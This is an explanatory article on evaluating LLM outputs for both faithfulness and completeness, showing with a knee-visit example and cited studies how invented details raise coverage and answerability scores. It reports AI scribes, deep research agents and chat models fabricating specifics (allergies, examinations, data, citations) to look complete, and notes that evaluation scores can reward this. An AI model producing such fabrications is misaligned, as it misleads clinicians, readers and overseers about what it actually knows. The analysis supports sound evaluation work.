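# Faithfulness and apparent completeness: how unsupported content raises coverage scores, and how to evaluate both together

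## How an invented detail can raise a completeness score

Language models write a lot of text that should be based on source material, such as document summaries, notes of medical visits, answers drawn from search results, and image descriptions. Evaluators check whether the source supports the statements in the text and whether the text includes everything it should. They usually score the two separately, but either score can mislead when read alone. The completeness score misleads in a less obvious way, because it can rise when a model makes something up.

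### The terms

The *source* is the material an output should be based on, such as a document, a transcript, a set of retrieved passages or an image. A *claim* is one statement in the output that a person can check on its own. For example, "she fell off her bicycle and hurt her right knee" contains two claims. *Faithfulness* is the share of an output's claims that the source supports. Researchers who study search engines would call this a precision measure, meaning the share of a system's output that is good.

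*Unsupported content*, which most of the literature calls hallucination, is any claim that the source contradicts or doesn't contain enough information to verify. Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, checked models' explanations of Formula 1 race strategy against timing data and labelled each claim supported, contradicted or unverifiable. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, call hallucinations "intrinsic" if they contradict the source and "extrinsic" if they can't be verified from it. For example, if an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019, a summary that gives 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. If the summary adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, and the article has nothing about China, that hallucination is extrinsic.

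*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) uses the same two words in a slightly different sense for news summaries. In that paper, an intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the document, even if the document does not directly contradict the result. The paper counts "former London mayoral candidate" as intrinsic because the article names the man and the race but never confirms that description. Anyone comparing rates of intrinsic error between papers has to check which definition each one uses.

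*Factuality* is whether a claim is true of the world, regardless of what the source contains. One of the models that Maynez and colleagues studied placed the London election in 2016. The article did not give the year, so the detail was unfaithful but correct. Their annotators found hallucinated content in more than 70% of single-sentence summaries of BBC articles, and over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were false. Those rates are for models from 2020, but researchers still distinguish factuality from faithfulness and disagree about how to treat unsupported claims that are true. Maynez and colleagues would accept such a claim if it improves the summary. Ji and colleagues report that most researchers are more cautious, since the source gives no means of checking these claims. How much tolerance makes sense depends on the use. A sports report may gain from background knowledge, but a medical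 note should not include a blood pressure that nobody measured, even if a measurement would have given the same number.

To measure completeness, an evaluator first lists the *items* that a complete output should convey, written as questions, key facts (often called nuggets) or rubric criteria. A *grader*, either a person or a model, then decides which items the output conveys. *Coverage* is the share of items that the grader marks as conveyed, which makes it a measure of recall.

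When the items are questions, *answerability* is the easiest thing for a grader to judge. It is the share of questions that a reader could answer from the output, whether or not the answers are right. *An Exam-based Evaluation Approach Beyond Traditional Relevance Judgments* (2024) describes a score that rises with the number of hidden exam questions one can correctly answer from a system's response. If the question bank has no answer key, a grader cannot use it to tell right answers from wrong ones. Annotators for *Controlled Retrieval-augmented Context Evaluation for Long-form RAG* (2025) read a machine-written report, marked each of 15 questions as answerable or unanswerable, and highlighted the words in the report that contained the answer. Their guidelines included the sentence "You do not need to verify external truth." Highlighting helps prevent annotators from carelessly marking a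 question as answerable, but the highlighted text may itself be invented.

Some coverage rules are even more lenient about errors. The grading prompt in *Thinking While Speaking* (2025), a work on voice assistants, gives substantial coverage credit once the key name or number appears in the response, even if the response attaches it to the wrong relation. A second score penalises distortions and fabrications but not omissions. Using separate scores is reasonable as long as readers look at both.

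### One visit, three summaries

A made-up case shows how much the two scores can differ. A patient comes to a clinic with a painful knee, and three systems each summarise the record of the visit. An evaluator has prepared ten questions that a good summary might answer. The record contains the answers to eight of them, but nothing about drug allergies or blood pressure.

| Question | Visit record | Output A | Output B | Output C |
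|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Which joint hurts? | Right knee | Right knee | Right knee | Right knee |
| 2. How did it start? | Fall from a bicycle | Fall from a bicycle | Fall from a bicycle | – |
| 3. How long ago? | Nine days | Nine days | Nine days | – |
| 4. What does the clinician suspect? | Ligament sprain | Ligament sprain | Ligament sprain | Ligament sprain |
| 5. Which painkiller did the clinician advise? | Paracetamol | Paracetamol | Paracetamol | – |
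| 6. When should the patient return? | In two weeks | In two weeks | In two weeks | – |
| 7. Is the knee swollen? | Yes | – | No | – |
| 8. Has the patient had an X-ray? | Not yet; patient to book one | – | Yes, today | – |
| 9. Any drug allergies? | Nothing | – | Penicillin | – |
| 10. What was the blood pressure? | Nothing | – | 128/82 | – |

Each filled cell under an output is one claim. Output A makes six claims, all supported by the record. Output B makes the same six and adds four invented ones. Two of these contradict the record on the swelling and the X-ray, and the other two fill in the allergy and the blood pressure, which are missing from the record. Output C is a single line with two supported claims. The raw scores come from counting these claims.

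| | Answerability | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Output A | 6/10 | 6/6 |
| Output B | 10/10 | 6/10 |
| Output C | 2/10 | 2/2 |

The fraction 6/10 appears twice and means different things. For A the ten are the evaluator's questions. For B they are B's own claims.

B gets a perfect answerability score and A a mediocre one, although B is just A with four errors added. One of those errors could cause harm, because a colleague who reads that the X-ray took place today has no reason to make sure that the patient books one. A summary that conveyed everything in the record and invented nothing would score 8/10, because the record doesn't answer two of the questions, so any summary that scores higher must contain something from elsewhere. An evaluator can notice this only by first checking which questions the record answers, and answerability scoring alone doesn't include that check. B does get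 a low faithfulness score, but A gets the same faithfulness score as C, which leaves out most of the visit. How to combine the two scores into one verdict is a further design choice.

The inventions in B are modelled on errors in real AI scribes, which are programs that draft the clinical note from a consultation. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and audited the resulting 565 notes. Two models tried to refute each suspected error, and 31.3% of the notes still had at least one that survived. In one consultation, the patient reported inflamed knees and the examination found swelling and redness, but the note recorded both as denied. In another, the note recorded an ECG as performed that day when the patient still had to arrange it with reception. A patient with chest pain gave an inaudible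 answer to the question about allergies, and the note recorded a definite allergy to aspirin, which could lead a later clinician to withhold the drug in a suspected heart attack. Two of the three products wrote up physical examinations for consultations held by telephone. These notes would have counted as complete on a checklist that covered only whether the note states the patient's allergies or the examination findings.

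Fox and colleagues describe a common pattern in the invented names, in which the scribes filled in unknowns with specifics instead of flagging them. One patient whose name was inaudible became "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. They did not count how often a product flagged an unknown, so the audit shows that this happens but not how often. The scribes also had no patient record to take a name from, which made some inventions more likely than they would be in a hospital. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with a verified failure to 24.8%.

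### Why added text cannot lower a recall score

The arithmetic behind B's perfect score is older than language models. In *The relationship between Recall and Precision*, Buckland and Gey (1994) define a search system's recall as the number of relevant documents it has retrieved divided by the number in the collection. Retrieving another document doesn't change the denominator, and it can't lower the numerator because "retrieved documents are never unretrieved". A system can therefore reach 100% recall by retrieving the whole database. Stanford NLP's textbook chapter on evaluation makes the same point and adds that, in a good system, precision usually falls as more documents are retrieved.

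Answerability inherits this property. Suppose there are N questions, and let aᵢ be 1 if the output contains an answer to question i and 0 if it does not. Then

answerability = (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_N) / N.

When a writer appends text to an output, the answers already there remain, so no aᵢ drops from 1 to 0, while some may rise from 0 to 1. N does not change because the evaluator fixed the list beforehand, so the completeness score stays level or goes up. Faithfulness, however, has a denominator that grows with the output. If s of n claims have support, and the writer adds m claims of which u have support, faithfulness moves from s/n to (s + u)/(n + m). From A to B, it falls from 6/6 to (6 + 0)/(6 + 4).

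An invented answer can raise an answerability score because the grader checks only whether an answer is there. Search-engine recall doesn't have this flaw. It counts only the relevant documents retrieved, so adding irrelevant results wastes the reader's time without improving the score. A search engine is also limited to documents that exist, whereas a language model can make up an answer to any question on the list.

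This argument assumes that the grader credits an answer wherever it appears in the text. Unlike documents in a results list, one sentence can change how another is graded. If B had also mentioned pain in the left knee, a strict grader might have withdrawn the credit for question 1. A real grader may also miss answers in a very long output. Both cases depart from the score as defined, so an evaluator should not rely on them to deter invented details.

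A system that has no information about allergies scores 0 on question 9 if it leaves the subject out. It also scores 0 if it writes that the record does not mention allergies, because that sentence doesn't say what the patient is allergic to, even though it is the most useful thing the system could tell a clinician. If the system invents an answer and writes "penicillin", it scores 1.

Ordinary question-answering tests create a milder form of the same incentive. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with students who bluff in a written exam, and observes that bluffs tend to be specific, such as "September 30" when an honest answer would be "sometime in autumn". If a correct answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and a blank score 0, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p. Guessing is therefore never worse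 than leaving a blank, and is better whenever p is above zero. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong, yet it scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

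Those tests are graded against known answers, so a guess raises the score only when it is correct. Under answerability, every guess raises the score, as if p were always 1. Checking answers against a key would remove the credit for wrong guesses, but a guess still couldn't lower the score. With a key taken from the visit record, B's false statement that the knee is not swollen would score 0 on question 7, the same as A's omission of the swelling, so B would get no penalty for inventing the detail.

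Some measures of detail penalize invented details instead of rewarding them. *When More Words Say Less* (2026) tested a measure of how specific an image description is, which relies on CLIPScore, an automatic estimate of how well a text matches an image. The researchers took 37 descriptions that they had checked by hand for hallucinations and, three times, had a model change one detail in each so that it no longer matched the image. The mean rank, where lower is better, worsened from 17.05 to 30.91. The measure has some protection against false details because its calculation includes the image, which is the source. However, the researchers warn that it does not replace hallucination detection and works best when hallucinations are few. Their test also replaced a true detail with a false one, which is harder on the writer than B's case, where the false details were added to all the true ones.

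### The cloze reward of 2020

A hint of the problem appeared in data before the current generation of models. In *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Abstractive Summarization with Semantic-Driven Cloze Reward*, Huang, Wu and Wang (2020) were training a system to summarise news articles and wanted a training signal that tracked content better than word overlap does. They built cloze (fill-in-the-blank) questions from human-written summaries. From one containing "Federal Reserve increases interest rates", for instance, they removed the verb and offered four candidates: increases, signals, keeps and discussed. A separate question-answering model read the machine's summary and tried to fill the blank. The reward was the average probability it gave to the right answers, which makes it a coverage score whose items come from the human summary.

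To see how the score related to errors, they had three judges read summaries of 100 *New York Times* articles and mark three kinds of mistake. Summaries that took facts out of context, or that dropped or swapped elements of a sentence, received lower cloze scores overall. For hallucinations, meaning content absent from the article, they found "a slightly reversed relation", in which summaries with more of these errors tended to score higher. The same held for ROUGE, the standard measure of word overlap with a human summary.

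The relation was weak. Huang and colleagues infer it from a plot of score distributions and give no correlation coefficient for the cloze score. Their coefficients for ROUGE range only from −0.19 to 0.14 across its three variants and the three kinds of error. The judges agreed moderately on what counted as a hallucination (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Another explanation involves no fabrication. The judges found hallucination errors in 21% of the human-written summaries, and inspection showed that the writers had been drawing on general knowledge, for example by writing "Massachusetts" where the article had only "Boston". Since the cloze questions came from human summaries, some of the blanks may have required such background details. A machine summary that supplied them would get a higher cloze score, but the same words would be marked as hallucinations.

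A comparison between two of the systems agrees with the plot and is just as hard to interpret. The full system, trained with the cloze reward, scored higher for informativeness than a simpler version trained on ROUGE alone (4.12 against 3.94 on a five-point scale) and made fewer errors of the other two kinds. But 23% of its summaries contained hallucinations, against 9% for the simpler version. We cannot attribute these differences to the reward, because the full system also had a component that encoded the article as a graph of entities and relations. We also don't know how many of the additional details were false, because the judges did not separate general knowledge from fabrication, which the researchers thought would take too much expertise.

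## Why readers and model judges mistake detail for completeness

The simplest way to evaluate a text is to have a person or a model read it and rate it as a whole, or read two texts and pick the better one, without a question list or a claim-by-claim check. Suppose a colleague judges the three summaries of the knee visit this way, without the visit record. Output B answers four questions that output A leaves open, and nothing in its wording shows that "penicillin" and "128/82" are invented, so the system that wrote B looks more thorough.

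Completeness depends on how a text compares with its source. A reader who has only the text must guess at completeness from other features, most obviously length. Exact names and numbers also make a text seem complete, because people who give an exact figure have usually looked it up. A report with something under every expected heading looks finished, and citations suggest that the writer has consulted sources. These cues work fairly well for human writers, who need time and effort to find a measurement or a reference, but a language model can produce an invented blood pressure as easily as a real one.

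### Reports with every section filled

Deep research agents are programs that search the web over many steps and write a long report with citations. In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) examined about 1,000 of these reports and sorted their failures into 14 types. They first built a benchmark called FINDER, for which experts expanded 100 research questions from an earlier benchmark into detailed briefs and wrote checklists with 419 items in all. Some briefs make heavy demands on form. One requires a research paper of at least 6,000 words, with methodology and results sections and at least 30 peer-reviewed references. An agent can produce a report that looks like this even when it has found very little.

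The team classified the failures using grounded theory, a social science method that derives categories from the material instead of fixing them in advance. Five language models from different companies analysed individual runs and named the faults they found, starting from some concepts in earlier studies. Merging near-duplicates and dropping rare entries left 51 concepts. Over three rounds, three experts labelled samples of the runs and talked through their disagreements, which took about five hours each time. The resulting taxonomy, DEFT, has 14 failure types in three groups (reasoning, retrieval and generation). The team then coded 36 runs from two agents whose runs had not been used to build it, and found no new types.

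The most common type, at 18.95% of all coded failures, was "strategic content fabrication", which covers plausible but unfounded methods, data and case narratives that make a report look rigorous. Failure to gather enough outside information came second, at 16.30%. These percentages don't show how many reports contained each failure. The word "strategic" goes beyond the evidence, since coders can see that invented material looks scholarly but not whether a model meant to deceive. Human labels agreed well with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash (Krippendorff's alpha from 0.74 to 0.92), but this check covered only the three broad groups, so it doesn't measure how reliably coders recognise fabrication.

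One case study shows how a report can look complete when its content is unsupported. The brief asked Perplexity's agent to review two decades of work on corrosion inhibitors for carbon steel, using publication records from authoritative databases, statistical models and real industrial cases. The agent planned 13 sub-goals and 11 chapters. It could not access the databases, but it kept to its plan and filled each section with material it had generated itself. The OPPO team judged the result complete in structure and consistent in terminology. They used it as an example of "rigid planning strategy" because the agent never revised its plan, but most readers would also call the content fabricated. Because the categories overlap this much, the 18.95% figure can only be rough.

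Fabrication tended to occur alongside shallow searching, and the team contrasts reports that are "concise but false" with others that are wordy and disorganised. A reader who distrusts padding would therefore miss many of the reports that contain fabrication.

### What stands behind the citations

A reader can test a citation by following the link. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) automated this check in August 2025 for nine public systems, five of them deep research agents, using 303 questions. It split each answer into statements, extracted the full text of the listed sources, and used a model to judge whether each source supported each statement. It counted a relevant statement as unsupported only if none of the listed sources backed it, so a statement with the wrong citation could still pass.

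| Agent | Statements per answer | Sources listed | Relevant statements without support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 141.6 | 18.3 | 12.5% |
| You.com | 52.7 | 57.2 | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 36.7 | 3.6 | 90.2% |
| Perplexity | 30.1 | 7.7 | 97.5% |
| Gemini | 23.9 | 33.2 | 53.6% |

The agent with by far the longest answers also had the best support, so length alone is not a bad sign. The number of sources did not indicate how well answers were supported either. You.com's agent listed the most sources but never cited two thirds of them in its text, and it left three quarters of its relevant statements without support.

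The highest percentages need some caution. In a test of 100 support decisions, the model's labels correlated only moderately with human ones (0.62). About 15% of the links could not be read, and a statement that relied on one of those pages alone would have counted as unsupported. Perplexity's 97.5% is also hard to reconcile with the same audit's finding that 58% of that agent's citations pointed to a source that supported the statement. Both can be true only if most of the supporting citations were attached to statements that the model had classed as irrelevant to the question.

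Newer systems seem to do better, at least on questions with checkable answers. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) compared seven configurations of search-augmented models. Unfaithful citations appeared in 6.4% of answers based only on the short previews on the results page, and in 2.3% of answers where the model opened the page it cited. These rates count answers, whereas Venkit and colleagues counted statements within long answers, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Given identical search results, the configurations answered between 2.6% and 76.0% of questions without opening a page, so a citation can point to a page that neither the model nor the reader has opened.

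Following the citation links was often worthwhile. On one set of open questions, 27 of 33 citations were unfaithful when the answer was out of date, compared with 6 of 694 when it was current.

Some errors arise before the agent starts on the final text. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, reconstructed the full sequence of plans, searches and interim summaries behind each report, and checked the claims made along the way as well as those in the report. When a cited page did not support a claim, they searched everything else the agent had retrieved, and called the claim misattributed if they found support there and fabricated if they did not. Across six agents, 9.8% to 15.1% of claims were fabricated and 7.5% to 21.4% were misattributed. The rates would probably be lower on ordinary questions, because the 100 tasks were chosen as a stress test. Seventy-five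 were the ones on which two trial agents had hallucinated most, and the other 25 had no answer.

An invented claim in an early summary can steer the next search and make the later steps look well founded. Zhan and colleagues present this as an important cause of failure, but in the five agents for which they report it, under 2% of planned steps built on an earlier hallucination. Those agents more often dropped part of the request. They failed to address between 4% and 28% of the conditions in the user's question at any step, such as a requirement that a job be full-time. A reader who judges completeness by how full the report looks can easily overlook a missing condition, particularly if somebody else wrote the question.

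### What people vote for

The best evidence on human readers comes from *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025). For seven weeks in spring 2025, its public website let users ask anything, compare answers from two anonymous search-based chatbots, and vote for one. The site collected 12,652 votes on 13 models. Three experts judged 100 of the comparisons and, excluding ties, agreed with the user's choice 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The votes are therefore informative, but they also reflect a good deal of personal taste.

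To see which features went with winning, the researchers used a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise results into ratings. With one added feature it takes the form

P(A wins) = σ(s_A − s_B + β·d),

where s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two chatbots, d is the normalised difference between their answers on the feature, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and gives 0.5 for zero. A positive β means that users tended to choose the answer with more of the feature. For length, β was 0.334. Between two equally strong chatbots, a one-unit advantage in length would thus go with a win probability of about 58%. The effect was less than half as large (0.156) when users wanted a simple fact. For the number of citations, β was 0.209.

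The researchers then took about 800 conversations and had a model judge whether each cited page supported the claim beside it, was irrelevant to it or contradicted it. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. For many of the "irrelevant" citations, the page was on a related topic or the claim went slightly beyond what the page contained. Users would have had to open the page and read it closely to notice the mismatch.

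Miroyan and colleagues stress that this is a correlation. Answers with many citations may also have been broader or better in ways that users valued, and a vote for an answer is not a rating of its completeness. In a side experiment that comes a little closer to a controlled comparison, the team entered Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search in a general chat arena and hid the search version's citations. The search version won 143 votes and the plain version 156, with 245 ties. In the search arena, search-based chatbots beat the plain version by 126 votes to 90. Visible citations may not explain that result, because users there also asked more questions that needed current information, and the plain model faced many different opponents. A proper experiment would show randomly chosen users the same answer with and without the irrelevant citations. The researchers leave such controlled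 work to future studies.

### What model judges can see

Evaluators often replace human voters with model judges, which are cheaper. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 such judges 50,013 pairs of responses. Each judge picked an overall winner and, in separate calls, decided which response had more of each of 87 attributes. The researchers asked every attribute question twice, swapping the order of the responses, and counted an answer as stable only if the judge chose the same response both times. Six of the attributes concern completeness and invented content.

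| Attribute | Weight in the judges' own choices | Pairs with a stable reading | Match with reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer correctness | 3.94 | 34.9% | 78.8% |
| Hallucination rate | 2.30 | 30.7% | 44.9% |
| Completeness | 1.29 | 49.5% | 71.3% |
| Verbosity | 0.80 | 65.4% | 58.7% |
| Level of detail | 0.65 | 66.6% | 63.5% |
| Specificity | 0.59 | 64.6% | 64.1% |

The last column shows how often the dataset labels the response with more of the attribute as better. More detailed and more specific responses were labelled better in nearly two thirds of the pairs with a stable reading, while responses with fewer hallucinations were labelled better in only about 55%. The labels come from human voters, AI models or benchmark answers, depending on the dataset, so these figures don't show what the 21 judges prefer. The results also vary widely between datasets. The wordier response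 was labelled better 79% of the time in Nectar, which has AI-generated labels, but only 27% of the time in PPE Best-of-K, where the labels come from benchmarks. Tuning a judge to agree with Nectar would teach it to favour length.

The weights in the second column do describe the judges. Cao and colleagues fitted a model that predicts each judge's overall choices from its attribute readings, then scaled the weights so that their average absolute value is 1. Hallucination counts against a response, and its weight is more than three times the size of the weight for detail. These figures suggest that a simple preference for detail is not the main problem with model judges. The weights may understate the influence of detail, however, because the list includes many closely related attributes, such as depth, breadth and informativeness, and the fitted model divides the effect among them.

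The third column suggests a more convincing explanation, which is that a judge can penalise only the hallucinations it detects. The judges could tell which response was more detailed in two thirds of the pairs, but which one hallucinated more in under a third, although some of the remaining pairs must have had no difference to find. A judge that sees the two summaries without the visit record may still choose output B over output A, even if it penalises hallucination heavily, because it can easily see B's extra detail but not its errors.

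Automatic scores can also favor answers that contain unsupported content. In *Domain-Grounded Evaluation of LLMs in International Student Knowledge*, Daitx and Amar (2025) tested 14 models on questions about visas, admissions and scholarships from ApplyBoard, their employer. Their relevancy score compares an answer with the question alone and rewards answers that address it directly and fully. Two other scores compare the answer with reference material: faithfulness, and a measure of how many segments lack support, where lower is better. Claude Sonnet 4 and the open model GPT-OSS 20b tied for the highest relevancy (0.75), but Claude Sonnet 4 had the worst score for unsupported segments (0.35) and GPT-OSS 20b had the lowest faithfulness (0.51). The most faithful model, Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.84), was near the bottom for relevancy (0.66).

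A typical error in these answers was to add a plausible document to a list of visa requirements. Such an addition stays on topic, so it needn't lower a relevancy score. The figures are averages per model, though, and don't show that the most relevant individual answers contained the inventions. Across the 14 models, the correlation between relevancy and faithfulness is about −0.5, and without GPT-OSS 20b it shrinks to about −0.3. High relevancy is at least not evidence that an answer is supported. Length doesn't explain the pattern, since Claude Sonnet 4's answers averaged 492 tokens (word fragments), while GPT-5 in its "thinking" mode averaged 883 and tied for the best score on unsupported segments.

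### Faults that no checklist names

Still, there is a good case for having someone read the whole text, because a checklist covers only the faults its writer thought of. In the OPPO team's results, MiroFlow's English version and Tongyi DeepResearch had the highest checklist pass rates, at 72.2% and 67.5%, but their citation accuracy was only 22.7% and 18.2%. OpenAI's o3 Deep Research had the best citation accuracy, 66.0%, but passed only 57.5% of its checklist items. An evaluator who saw only the pass rates would have ranked these systems in the wrong order for readers who need to rely on the references.

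Open-ended reading also found methods that were named but not carried out. One brief asked for an assessment of power system technologies, with cost models, a Monte Carlo simulation (which estimates uncertainty from many random trials) and a standard framework for analysing a market's political and economic setting. The agent MiroThinker named the simulation but gave no probability distributions, sampling procedure or confidence intervals. It put the framework in a title, with no analysis under it. Someone looking for the simulation's results will notice that there was no simulation, but a grader who looks for each required method by name could mark both as present.

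Such a reading can also supply the items for later checklists. In an earlier usability study, experts from various fields used these systems on their own questions and identified 16 common failures. Venkit and colleagues turned those failures into eight measures that a program could compute. Whole-text judgments can also show that a coverage score is misleading, as when judges without a rubric preferred an untrained model to one trained on such a score.

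The readers who found these faults were better equipped to find them than a voter choosing between two polished answers. The OPPO coders worked from records of each run and were told to look for failures, and the experts in the usability study knew their subjects. In the knee case, a clinician with both the record and output B would probably worry far more about the false X-ray than about the invented blood pressure, but the two errors count the same when all ten questions have equal weight.

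## Deciding what counts as supported and what a complete output contains

Before scoring an output, an evaluator has to decide how far a claim may go beyond the source and still count as supported, and which items a complete output should convey. The knee case was scored with both decisions taken for granted, and different choices would have changed the scores.

### Where support ends

Under the narrowest rule, a claim counts as supported only if it appears in the source, in the same words or equivalent ones. A wider rule also allows whatever follows from the source, and the widest allows anything true. According to the record of the knee visit, the patient has not had an X-ray and is to book one. "The patient needs to book an X-ray" restates this and passes under every rule. "There is no X-ray result yet" isn't in the record but follows from it. "The clinician wants to rule out a fracture"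 is a guess at a motive that may well be right, but nobody could confirm it from the record.

*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) defines these boundaries formally for summaries. D is the document, E is knowledge of the world outside the document, and s is a sentence in the summary. D ⊨ s means D implies s. The last three columns show which categories each rule accepts.

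| Category | Condition | Stated in source | Follows from source | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | D ⊨ s, and D has an equivalent for every event, relation and state in s | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Implicitly supported | D ⊨ s, but D lacks some of those equivalents | No | Yes | Yes |
| Out-Dependent | D alone does not imply s, but D and E together do | No | No | Yes |
| Fabricated | D and E together do not imply s, and D does not contradict it | No | No | No |
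| Contradicting | D ⊨ not-s | No | No | No |

In their example of an Out-Dependent sentence, the article mentions that Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and the summary states that he won the Masters Tournament six times. A reader can verify this only if they know that the Masters winner receives a green jacket.

Two annotators labelled 2,044 sentences from summaries by a range of models. They labelled 61% explicitly supported, 13% implicitly supported and 9% Out-Dependent, so the share of acceptable sentences is 61%, 74% or 83% depending on which labels count as acceptable. The choice matters even more for GPT-5. Only about 6% of its sentences were fabricated or contradicted the document, but another 16% needed outside knowledge or could be read in more than one way. A strict evaluator could therefore report an error rate of about 22% and a lenient one about 6% from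 the same labels.

Some evaluators instead count only claims that the source contradicts. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) examines systems that answer legal questions from retrieved documents, and reports every rate twice, once counting all unsupported claims as hallucinations and once counting only contradicted claims. Output B in the knee case has a rate of 4/10 by the first count and 2/10 by the second, because the record doesn't mention allergies or blood pressure. The paper calls the second version "strict", although it produces the lower number, so readers should check what the label means before comparing rates.

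Existing labels can also change when someone applies the rule more carefully. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compares a refined annotation of RAGTruth, a collection of model answers with hallucinations marked by hand, with the original labels. The two sets of labels differed in 1,546 cases, and in 676 of those the original annotators had marked nothing. Of the 3,540 newly marked passages, 39% generalised beyond the source, 18% presented an inference as a fact, and 8% added the model's prior knowledge. A further 25% were inconsistencies in numbers or logic, which are errors under almost any rule.

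Even experts disagree about whether borderline claims are supported. In *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), 25 clinicians checked statements about 100 hospital patients against the patients' notes, with three clinicians labelling each statement as supported, not supported or not addressed. On short claims taken from model-written text, they agreed 88.5% of the time. Where at least one clinician had chosen "not supported", agreement fell to 34%. Some of that drop is inevitable, because this subset excludes statements that all three called supported. Still, an evaluator shouldn't rely on one person's labels for difficult cases.

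### True additions that the source lacks

The argument for accepting true additions is that good writers make them. Maynez and colleagues give the example of an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of the President without connecting the two. A journalist would write "President Obama". Their annotators marked unsupported content in 76.9% of the summaries that BBC journalists had written for their own articles and in 73.1% of the best model's summaries, so the model was slightly more faithful by the source-only rule. When the researchers also accepted summaries whose additions were true, the share of the model's summaries that passed rose from 26.9% to 34.7%. They didn't check the journalists' additions because they presumed them to be factual. On that presumption, all the journalists' summaries would pass the wider rule, and the journalists would rank above the model.

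One objection to adding unsupported information is that a reader cannot trace it to the source. *Towards Clinical Encounter Summarization* (Shing, Shivade and colleagues, 2021) argues that faithfulness matters far more than factuality in a clinical summary, because unsupported information makes the summary less transparent whether or not it is true. A clinician who searches the notes for the basis of such a statement will not find it.

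A general truth may also not apply to the case at hand. Suppose a summary of the knee visit adds that the patient can take paracetamol up to four times a day. That is ordinary advice for adults and might be useful, but it could be wrong for someone with liver disease, and the clinician may have advised something else. Chung and colleagues show a real error of this sort. A model wrote that a patient was intubated because of worsening septic shock, a common reason for intubation, but according to the notes, staff had intubated the patient for a procedure.

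For medical notes, legal answers and other text that will be treated as a record, the best rule is usually to accept what the source states and what follows from it. The narrowest rule suits jobs in which wording matters, such as extracting contract terms or quotations, and makes judgments easier to check. News writing, teaching and general question answering can accept true additions if someone can verify them. Systems that answer from retrieved documents could either allow such additions or exclude them. *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* (2024) requires every claim to be derivable from the documents, but acknowledges that many applications expect the model to use its own knowledge as well. Its definition of hallucination also includes missing claims from the correct answer and refusing an answerable question. A hallucination rate based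 on that definition combines omissions with inventions, which a joint evaluation needs to measure separately.

An evaluator who is unsure which rule to adopt can label contradictions, false additions and true additions separately. They can then easily recalculate the score under another rule. With a single yes-or-no label for support, they would have to read everything again.

### Where the list of items comes from

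The list of items a complete output should contain can come from the source, a human-written reference, the question or task alone, or the answers of several models. Each of these options omits some items and adds others.

| Items drawn from | Leaves out | Brings in |
|---|---|---|
| The source | Things the reader needs to know that the source lacks | Minor details that no summary needs |
| A human-written reference | Supported facts that the writer passed over | Facts that the writer knew from elsewhere |
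| The question alone | Findings that nobody thought to ask about | Questions that the source cannot answer |
| Several models' answers | Facts that every model missed | Inventions |

The source is the safest place to find the items a complete output must contain, because an output can then convey every item without inventing anything. The evaluator still has to choose among the source's facts. In one collection of hospital records, the notes for an admission averaged 703 sentences, and the doctor's account of the hospital course averaged about 24. If the evaluator turned every fact in the notes into an item, an output would have to reproduce the notes to count as complete.

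The ten questions in the knee case were based on what a visit summary usually contains and written without looking at the record, which is why two of them cannot be answered from the record. Such a list can still reveal a gap in the record that a clinician would want to know about.

Pooling models' answers takes little effort, and the pool may contain points that a single writer would overlook. If the evaluator pooled only outputs A and C, the list would have six items and A would score 6/6, although it omits the swelling and the X-ray. Adding B would bring in those two questions, but with wrong answers, along with a penicillin allergy and a blood pressure reading. Keeping only the items that several models agree on would help if their mistakes were independent, but models trained on similar text may well make the same guess.

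Unlike the other lists, a reference written by a person who knows the case reflects a judgement about what matters. Suppose the clinician in the knee case also writes a summary with eight facts: the right knee, the bicycle fall, the suspected sprain, the paracetamol, the return visit, the X-ray still to be booked, no known drug allergies, and a blood pressure of 124/80. The clinician asked about allergies and took the blood pressure during the visit but entered neither in the record. The summary omits the swelling and the nine days since the fall.

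Comparing an output with both the record and this reference reveals two kinds of "extra" claim. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for what models lose in further training, scores them separately. A claim is a hallucination if the provided context doesn't support it, and overreach if the reference answer doesn't support it. The coverage score is the share of the reference's claims that appear in the output. Output A's statement that the fall happened nine days ago is overreach but not hallucination, since the record contains it and the clinician's summary doesn't. A guess of "no known drug allergies" would be hallucination but not overreach, since only the summary supports it. An evaluator who has only the reference would penalise the statement about the fall and reward the guess about allergies.

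### References that contain more than the source

A reference that contains facts missing from the source is a contaminated target, even if it is accurate, because an output can reach full coverage only by inventing those facts. In the knee case, a summary that stays within the record can convey at most six of the clinician's eight facts.

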